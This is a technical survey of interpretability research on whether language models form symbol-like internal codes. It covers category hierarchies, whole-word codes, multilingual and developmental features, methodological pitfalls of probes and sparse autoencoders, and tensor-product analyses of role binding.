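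Across the four models, the directions identified the right parent in 74 to 84 per cent of cases on average, compared with below 2 per cent when parent labels were shuffled within each level. This is good evidence of reuse, because a relation learned on one part of a hierarchy worked on another. The reuse was limited, however, because the models represented the five domains with different sets of directions, although the arrangement inside each set was similar.

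The researchers then edited the activations, for example by subtracting the direction for *part of France* from Paris and adding the one for *part of Germany*. They counted this edit as a success if Germany became more likely than France. On Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same size. The correct target ranked first among all possible answers in 31 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent before the edit.

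Results were weaker in other settings. Qwen3 14B's directions identified the parents of organisms 80 per cent of the time, but edits succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. Perhaps the model uses the information in another form.

In a real hierarchy, changing an item's parent should also update its higher categories. Moving Paris to Japan should put it in Asia, while moving it to Germany should leave it in Europe. Sakata and colleagues found that editing only the direct parent could produce both kinds of result, though success varied by domain and model. Of all the evidence on categories, this comes closest to showing that the network uses them as a hierarchy.

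### From fragments to words

Combining parts into wholes is a more basic problem, because tokens often split words in awkward places. Llama 2, for example, splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of these pieces has a useful meaning, so the model has to combine them to represent the word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues showed in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) that Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word at the last piece. They took words that the model normally reads as one token, such as *cats*, and split them into pieces such as *ca* and *ts*. By layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the vector for the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. For misspelled words, this happened about 40 per cent of the time.

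Words that always take several tokens have no ready-made vector to compare with. For these, the researchers took the activity at the last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With activity from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the right word in up to 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 23 per cent of words, the model failed to produce the right word with activity from any layer.

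In the first two or three layers, attention gathers information from the earlier fragments of a word. Then the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, add a code for the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the few feedforward updates that carried this code, they could recover the word only 18 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. Removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

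They also tested whether the model used the code for anything else. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Removing random updates reduced this to 74 per cent, and removing the updates for the country's name reduced it to 41 per cent. The model evidently used the whole-word code to look up the capital.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found different evidence of the same process. They trained probes to identify nearby tokens from each activation vector. At most positions, the probes could still recover the current and previous tokens after several layers. But at the last token of a name such as *Star Wars*, or of an ordinary word made of several tokens, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. A representation of the whole name or word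 seems to replace those of its individual tokens, though information about the tokens may remain in a form the probes can't read.

Feucht and colleagues turned this drop into a score and used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for the model's hidden vocabulary. The drop does help identify words, but the score detected them poorly. In Llama 2 7B, it recovered about 1,800 sequences, of which 45 per cent were words or names, and missed nearly all the other multi-token words in the articles. In Llama 3 8B, which has four times as many tokens in its built-in vocabulary, only 5 per cent of the recovered sequences were words or names. Some of the others were stock phrases such as "thank you for your understanding".

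Two practical uses support the basic finding. Sakata and colleagues read each multi-token name from its last token, which would not have worked if the model hadn't gathered the name there. Kaplan and colleagues also used whole-word codes to give Llama 2 new single tokens, training small conversion tables and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic text, the model predicted the new whole-word token correctly 40 per cent of the time, about as often as the original model predicted the word's first fragment. On English Wikipedia, it was correct only 17 per cent of the time.

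This is a shallow part-whole hierarchy. The model looks up a word's code after processing its spelling, as if finding an entry in a dictionary. *Break a leg* needs such an entry because its meaning doesn't follow from its words. *Cats chase dogs* shouldn't need one because its meaning does follow from its words, but these findings don't show how a model would build a code for it.

### Shared across languages

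A feature that responds to the same thing in English, German and Arabic would be stronger evidence for symbols than one that responds to a word in a single language, because the single-language feature could still depend on the word's spelling.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searched about two million features across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were each specific to one language. These features, and those shared by two to eight languages, were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine to fifteen languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. A plausible interpretation is that the model first processes what languages share, then switches to a particular language as it prepares its output.

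Few features are language-specific, but the rest are not necessarily universal, since a feature can miss the cut-off for many reasons. A feature that is active in fifteen languages may not represent a shared meaning either, because it could simply detect digits or full stops. A stricter test is to give the model translations of the same sentence, check that the same feature is active in each, and then change that feature to see whether the model's answer changes in every language.

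In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed features for subject-verb agreement during the training of three models of about a billion parameters, including the multilingual BLOOM. They selected features by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall without them, rather than by activity alone. In their account, features tied to particular tokens or languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. This trend is consistent with the idea that training produces reusable codes, although they describe it only qualitatively.

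### When features appear

Features are hard to compare across training because separate dictionaries number and divide them differently. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to many copies of a model saved during training. Each feature has the same activity in every copy, but its direction can differ between copies. If a feature is useless in an early copy, fitting the crosscoder shrinks the feature's direction there towards zero, so the direction's length shows when the feature forms.

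Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of open language models, from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features were present in the random starting network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. After that, the features rotated slowly and mostly lasted.

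*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports similar timing in two smaller Pythia models. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training (1,430 steps) than afterwards. By the end of that period, a "scaffold" of about 50 stable features was largely in place.

More complex features tended to arise later in training. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which reflect the same copying pattern as the induction heads described earlier, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The link was much looser in a wider sample of 100 features from the smallest model, whose complexity was scored by another language model. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the time it reached peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounted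 for about a tenth of the variation.

Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar progression in Pythia 1B. After a billion tokens, important features included detectors for the fragments *-ans* and *-ists*. By 4 billion there was one for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion one for nouns formed from verbs. This fits the strongest-patterns-first principle from the last section, since a frequent word ending is easy to learn, while the class of nouns formed from verbs includes many different spellings.

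These studies show when codes form, but so much changes during training that the timing can't single out compression pressure as the cause.

### Against the four tests

| Evidence | Same across surface forms | Reused in new contexts | Combines by role | Affects the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-word codes (Kaplan and colleagues) | Yes for split words, less often for typos | Yes, in a new prompt | No test | Yes, including answers about capitals |
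| Category vectors (Park and colleagues) | Partly, across different words in a category | Yes, for held-out words | No test | Yes, but only through the last layer |
| Parent directions (Sakata and colleagues) | No direct test | Yes, in new branches of a domain | No test | Often, but weakly in some models |
| Agreement features (Bayazit and colleagues) | Some, across languages | Yes, across sentences | No direct test | Yes, by estimated effect |

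The column is empty partly because of the tools. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum, so its list of active features has the problem with word order that McCoy and colleagues described. The information about who is chasing whom might be in a separate feature for *cat as chaser*, in the strengths of the features, or in the part of the vector that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct. A transformer can also keep the two animals apart by storing them at different positions in the text, which an analysis of one position at a time will miss.

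Induction features come closest to representing a role that any item can fill, though the resemblance is limited. They respond when an item recurs, whatever the item is. To copy what came next, the model only has to match the current item to an earlier one. It doesn't have to represent, for example, that "the cat" is the subject of a sentence.

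## How can probes and feature analysis show symbols that the network does not use?

Much of the evidence for codes inside language models comes from probes, sparse autoencoders and fitted maps. Researchers train these tools on a network's activations, so the structure they find may come from the tool or the text rather than the network.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve on its own. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context, so *dog* might always count as a preposition. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed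 only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organises words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that individual words are easier to recognise there.

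But random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that *love* can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags even though other comparisons had suggested it was highly selective. It questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags. An activation vector often identifies the word, and the word determines its tag. So low selectivity is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

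Researchers can also design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant it. Earlier states work more often, so a probe might succeed by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels.

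### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If xᵢ is an activation vector, yᵢ its label and θ the probe's weights, the description length is

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode its errors. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags may be accurate, but encoding its weights takes many bits.

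Voita and Titov estimated this total in two ways. One method uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. The other encodes the labels with prequential coding, described earlier for whole networks. If the activations are well organised for the task, the probe learns quickly and later labels need few bits.

The two methods gave similar results. These are the figures from the method that encodes the weights:

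| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 | 267,000 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 | 470,000 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags with eight of the ten probe designs, but their description length was longer with all ten.

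This measure uses compression to test a probe. It counts the bits needed to describe the labels and the probe, not the network's weights or activity, so a low value doesn't show that the network compresses anything.

### Information that nothing uses

Voita and Titov also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes on the first random layer still identified parts of speech 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 for the trained layer. Although untrained, the random layers passed on enough information about each word and its neighbours for a probe to predict the word's part of speech. The difference in description length was larger, with 273,000 bits for the random layer and 209,000 for the trained one.

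A trained network can carry information that it doesn't use to make predictions. An intervention tests for this more directly than a probe, because changing a representation that the network doesn't use should not affect the output. The strongest interventions start with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm.

The correct completion of the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is *Juana*. One possible algorithm records in an internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Researchers can test for this variable as follows.

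1. Run the network on this prompt and on another in which the person named first does the giving.
2. Use a map to convert both activation vectors into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second vector into the first, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue.
4. Check whether the answer changes to *Kristi*, as the algorithm predicts.

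Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result. A high score seems to show where the variable is and that the network uses it, although researchers usually train the map to make the swaps succeed.

### A map that does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm for the network's task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that can produce it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

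Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so the map has enough information to compute the algorithm's answer after a swap. It can then convert the swapped coordinates into an activation that makes the network output that answer, even though the map did the computation.

The problem also appears in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested for the name-giving algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy was perfect at every size for untrained models, which have no such algorithm to find.

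Simpler maps are more informative. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance, and only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. Non-linear maps also needed fewer layers as training progressed. The complexity of the map needed therefore distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than the map's accuracy does, much as description length does for probes.

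Testing on new examples is another check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear maps failed. The directions that Sakata and colleagues found for parent concepts look more credible by this standard, since they came from linear maps and worked on new branches of a hierarchy.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a feature doesn't prove that the network lacks a real code for number, because that code might be non-linear.

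Philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether a loose enough mapping lets almost any system count as carrying out any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind, because many had expected causal requirements to solve the problem. A causal test is informative only if researchers restrict which mappings they allow.

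### Tidy features from random weights

Sparse autoencoders raise a problem for Schmidhuber's claim because they are trained to rebuild each activation vector from only a few reusable parts. If the activity breaks down into such parts, the cause could be pressure for short codes in the autoencoder rather than in the network.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which words in other examples activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained networks. The gap was larger in the smallest models.

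The text itself may explain part of this result. Suppose an input vector is already a sum of a few items from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the items' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. A random layer can therefore preserve the sparse structure of language, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may strengthen it. When they destroyed this structure by giving each occurrence of a word its own random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

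However, features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Some of these broader features also had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores miss this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing real. Features that link many words are therefore better evidence of learning than features that are easy to describe.

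### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each feature a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly the same as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

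This baseline is only partly random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The autoencoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, performance fell further. In one design, the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In another, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The standard scores can therefore detect some learning, but they don't reliably show whether individual features are the network's own.

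A test with artificial data gives more direct evidence. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

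### No single list of parts

If a dictionary recovers the network's real features, retraining it should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They paired features across two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two features was at least 0.7 for both their input directions and their output directions.

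On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

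A feature that appears in only one run may still be real. The network might have more real features than a dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. Larger dictionaries agreed less, although this explanation might lead us to expect more agreement. That result isn't decisive, because small dictionaries may agree only by finding the same common features. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activity were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of active features.

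Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether dictionaries find a unique, complete set of indivisible features. They transferred features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others mostly duplicated or combined what the smaller dictionaries already contained.

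Combined features matter most for claims about symbols because they can hide reusable parts. As in the earlier *dog* example, a large dictionary can describe a blue square with one feature instead of separate features for *blue* and *square*.

To look for smaller parts within features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions learned by the first. It split a feature for *Einstein* into parts that included *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*, so the original feature was not indivisible. But the second autoencoder is also trained to favour sparse combinations. Its parts, like the original features, need to be checked before anyone treats them as symbols the network uses.

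### When the general feature goes silent

Sparse autoencoders can also miss a hierarchy that the network does use. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with the general feature *starts with S* and the specific feature *short*.

In their toy version, the general feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs. The specific one is active on 5 per cent, and only when the general one is active. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. An autoencoder can rebuild every vector perfectly in two ways:

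| Dictionary | General feature only (20% of inputs) | Both features (5% of inputs) | Average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | *starts with S* at 1 | *starts with S* at 1 and *short* at 1 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | *starts with S* at 1 | a combined *short* feature at 1.41 | 0.27 |

The combined feature points halfway between the two original directions, so it needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Absorption has lower total activity and uses fewer features, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The general feature is then inactive on a fifth of the inputs where it should be active. If specific features covered 20 per cent of all inputs instead of 5, that share would rise to four fifths.

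Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not respond to *short*. A separate *short* feature did, and it contained a small component of the S direction. When they switched off the *short* feature, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. If they removed the S component first, switching off the feature had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about S even though the feature labelled *starts with S* was inactive. Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

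Matryoshka autoencoders address this problem by training several nested dictionaries at once. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activations by itself, and so must each longer part, up to the whole dictionary. If the smallest dictionary in the toy example contains only *starts with S*, and that feature is inactive on *short*, the squared error on *short* is 2 instead of 1. Absorption therefore increases the error in the small dictionary, even though it still reduces activity in the full one.

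*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) says that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption. The design helps less when the general and specific features are both in the smallest dictionary, because the specific feature is then available at every level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity. In tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka design was one of three that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

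Nesting also creates a new risk for claims about hierarchy. It pushes broad features into the small dictionary and narrow ones into the rest, so the method itself partly produces any broad-to-narrow order in the result.

### Labels that claim too much

Even a real feature can have the wrong label. In one of Heap and colleagues' untrained networks, a feature's strongest examples all contained the word *trainers*, referring to tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes. The automatic description began with "nouns denoting people who train others", but the examples suggest that the feature detects the word itself rather than that concept.

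The usual tests can miss this kind of error. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. Suppose a feature responds only to the word *dog*, but its label is *animals*. The label fits all 50 activating texts, since dogs are animals. If only two of the random texts mention other animals, the label wrongly predicts activity in those two and scores 98 per cent. Testing it on texts about cats and horses would expose the mistake.

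A feature can also be inactive on cases that seem to fit its label, as the *starts with S* feature was on *short*. Researchers can't find these gaps by looking only at examples where the feature is active. They need to choose test cases based on the label's meaning and then check whether the feature is active on them.

### Controls for a claim of internal symbols

- **Random labels.** The probe should do clearly worse, or need many more bits, on labels that allow the same shortcuts but lack the proposed structure.
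- **Random weights.** The same analysis should give a weaker result on an untrained network with the same architecture.
- **New cases.** Probes and maps should work on words, names or branches of a hierarchy that researchers left out when fitting them.
- **Specific effects.** An edit should change the output as predicted, leave unrelated answers alone, and work better than random edits of the same size.
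- **Repeated analysis.** The feature should reappear with different random seeds and dictionary sizes.
- **Near misses.** The label should hold for cases chosen by meaning, including ones that don't activate the feature strongly.
- **Data without a hierarchy.** The method should not find an equally convincing tree where none exists.

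## Do the codes combine and act like symbols?

Combination by role has the least evidence so far of the four tests. The sentiment unit, the whole-word codes and the category directions each stand for one thing, and the experiments on them did not test how a network records which thing does what to another.

### The binding problem

Adding up the codes for the words in a sentence loses their order. If *cats* is (1, 2), *chase* is (2, 2) and *dogs* is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (6, 5). Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, usually when discussing the brain.

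One solution is to have a separate code for every pair of a word and a position, such as *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. The codes can then be added without confusion, but 10,000 words and 20 positions would require 200,000 of them, whereas a system that could combine separate word and position codes would need only 10,020. Anything the network learned about *cats-as-subject* would also not carry over to *cats-as-object*. Fodor and Pylyshyn made much the same complaint about adding detectors.

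### Multiplying fillers by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed another solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. Every filler and every role has a vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in its role's vector binds the two and gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids represents the whole structure.

Take the vectors above for *cats* and *dogs*, let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb. Binding *cats* to the subject role gives a grid whose first row is (1, 1) and whose second row is (2, 2). The two sentences now come out differently:

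| | *cats chase dogs* | *dogs chase cats* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's grid | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object's grid | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The first column of the sum is (4, 3) in both sentences, which is *cats* plus *dogs*. The second column differs and shows who is chasing whom.

Multiplying each row of the sum by (0.5, 0.5) and adding the products recovers the subject of "cats chase dogs". The first row gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the vector for *cats*. This works because the same operation gives 1 for the subject role and 0 for the object role, so anything bound to the object role cancels out. Using (0.5, −0.5) instead recovers (3, 1), the vector for *dogs*. Recovery is exact only if no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. Role vectors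 with two numbers therefore allow exact recovery for only two roles, and a third role for the verb would need a third number. With more roles, the recovered filler is approximate but often still recognisable.

A real network's activity is a list, not a grid, and its numbers need not line up with any of this. The general form is therefore

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W flattens, stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. The activity h can have this structure even if no single number in it corresponds to cats or to subjects.

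### Replacing activity with an equation

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks have this structure with a method called DISCOVER, which works as follows.

1. Record the network's vectors for many inputs.
2. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
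4. On new inputs, put the equation's vector in place of the network's own and let the rest of the network continue.

The approximation accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network then produces the entire correct output. Researchers train the permissive maps in the last section to make swaps succeed. The fitting in step 3 avoids that weakness because its only goal is to match the network's activity.

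The first networks they studied manipulated lists of one to six letters. Some copied the list, some reversed it, and some interleaved letters from its two ends, so that Q M Z V R became Q R M V Z. They used four architectures: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer whose output stage received only one vector for the whole list. The last matters because an ordinary transformer can avoid the binding problem in this task by keeping each letter in its own vector.

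The best roles gave a letter's position from both ends, such as "second from the left and fourth from the right". With these roles, average approximation accuracy was 0.973 for the single-vector transformer that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations of task and architecture. The equation could replace everything the network had computed about the input with almost no effect on its answers.

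Several comparisons suggest that the equation did not succeed through flexibility alone. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than two-way positions in every setting, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-way positions. Counting only from the left generally worked better for copying than for reversing, while counting only from the right generally worked better for reversing. Giving every letter the same role, which discards order, failed on all three tasks.

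McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the order of the input doesn't matter. The equation without order worked reasonably well for these networks, so the method found strong evidence of positions mainly where the task required them. None of these networks learned by predicting a natural stream of data, so the results don't show whether prediction alone produces the structure that networks can learn when a task demands it.

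### Order at the full stop

The language models are closer to Schmidhuber's case because they learned mostly from prediction. McCoy and colleagues studied seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Google's Gemma 3 27B, and took the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence. As in the experiment described at the start, they trained a second network to reconstruct the text from this vector, then gave that network the version of the vector calculated from the equation instead.

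The second network made no errors with the equation's vectors on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", where the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists of nouns, two-way positions did about as well as the real activity. Roles that identified each noun by the one before it did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 two-way positions.

The result was less expected for sentences with varied grammar. Roles based on grammatical position, such as "adjective modifying the object", fitted worse than positions in the word order, even when the second network had to produce a parse instead of the sentence itself. The full stop therefore seems to carry a record of the words in order, from which the second network can work out the grammar. This is evidence that the code binds words to positions, but not that it represents a hierarchy of phrases.

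In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) measured how much of the activity such an equation captures. For simple sentences with one fixed structure, it captured over 90 per cent of the variation in three models designed to turn sentences into vectors. For three ordinary language models, they report only that it captured more than 60 per cent. The remaining variation may be noise, or information about the sentence beyond its subject, verb and object.

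They also used the fitted equation to build probes without training them. A linear probe for the subject cancels the other roles and compares what is left with the known fillers, much like reading out *cats* above. The constructed probes largely matched trained ones. The subject and object probes used the same set of filler vectors, so their success suggests that the models reuse one code for *chef* in both positions.

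### Editing one part of a structure

Reconstruction by a second network doesn't show that the language model itself uses the structure. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b problems involving arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence transformation. They replaced the model's vectors for each entire problem, in every layer, and had it answer using the replacements.

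In the best equation, each token's vector contained that token and all earlier ones. Each role consisted of the earlier word's original position and the position of the vector that now contained it. With these roles, GPT-OSS did nearly as well as with its own activity, losing at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Equations in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the model seems to store several bound items in one vector and must therefore solve the binding problem there.

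The equation also predicts how to change one part of a structure while leaving the rest alone. To make 3 into 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, subtract the code for 3 in its position and add the code for 8 in the same position. The answer should change from −14 to −34. To move an adjective from the object to the subject, subtract the adjective bound to one role and add it bound to the other. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Some of the results were:

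| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other edits must have worked much less well. Still, moving a relative clause is a demanding test, because the model also had to change a verb inside the clause from singular to plural to match the different noun it now described.

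When the researchers changed only the vectors at the word's own position, edits to fillers worked almost as well, but edits to roles worked much less well. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word's position but spreads information about structure over the tokens that follow.

A simpler explanation is that these edits only change a word's numerical position in the sentence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move *popular* from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the adjective moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, either edit should work on either sentence.

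Across eight comparisons of this kind, the right edit succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. The wrong edit succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time with prepositional phrases, but sometimes far more often with relative clauses, up to 61 per cent. The model's roles therefore largely reflect grammar, but in complicated sentences they also partly reflect word order.

### Pairs the equation had not seen

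A network can have a separate code for every pair even when the fit is good and edits succeed. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial encoder that had a random, unrelated vector for each letter in each position, and so had no shared codes for letters or positions. DISCOVER still fitted it very well.

Leaving some pairs out when fitting the equation distinguishes the two possibilities. If a network combines fillers and roles systematically, the equation can predict the code for *C in third place* from *C* in other places and other letters in third place. It can't do this if each pair has its own code, because the data then contain no information about the missing one. DISCOVER failed completely on the missing pairs for the artificial encoder but succeeded for another random encoder, built as a tensor product.

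If the equation gets the familiar pairs right, it can still get the others right by chance. A random arrangement of *n* unfamiliar letters in *n* gaps has a 1 in *n*! chance of being correct, which is 1 in 2 for two letters and 1 in 120 for five. All seven language models beat chance, as did every letter network except the ordinary transformer trained on interleaving. GPT-OSS clearly beat chance on five of its six tasks, but not on arithmetic. In runs with two unseen pairs, accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00 on the other five tasks and 0.43 on arithmetic, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

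McCoy and colleagues don't explain the exception, though they note that a failure could come from noise. The equation may have been fitted to too little data, since each position was missing several of the ten digits. GPT-OSS may also represent the same number differently depending on how it is about to use it. The edits to arithmetic problems worked well, but they used number-position pairs from the data used to fit the equation, so they don't show that GPT-OSS binds numbers to positions systematically.

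The result also depends on a penalty used in fitting the equation. Without it, the equation can fit a separate code for every pair even when the network uses shared codes. For three language models and five unseen pairs, accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty pushes the filler and role vectors to use as few dimensions as possible, so the analysis itself favors short descriptions. The penalty could not have created the regularity, because predictions for unseen pairs would then have been wrong, but the results with the penalty don't show whether the network was under similar pressure toward short descriptions.

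### What a good fit leaves open

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves. An earlier version of the method could learn them, but they wanted to study how networks encode structure, so they used inputs whose structure they already knew. They might therefore miss a role scheme that nobody thought of.

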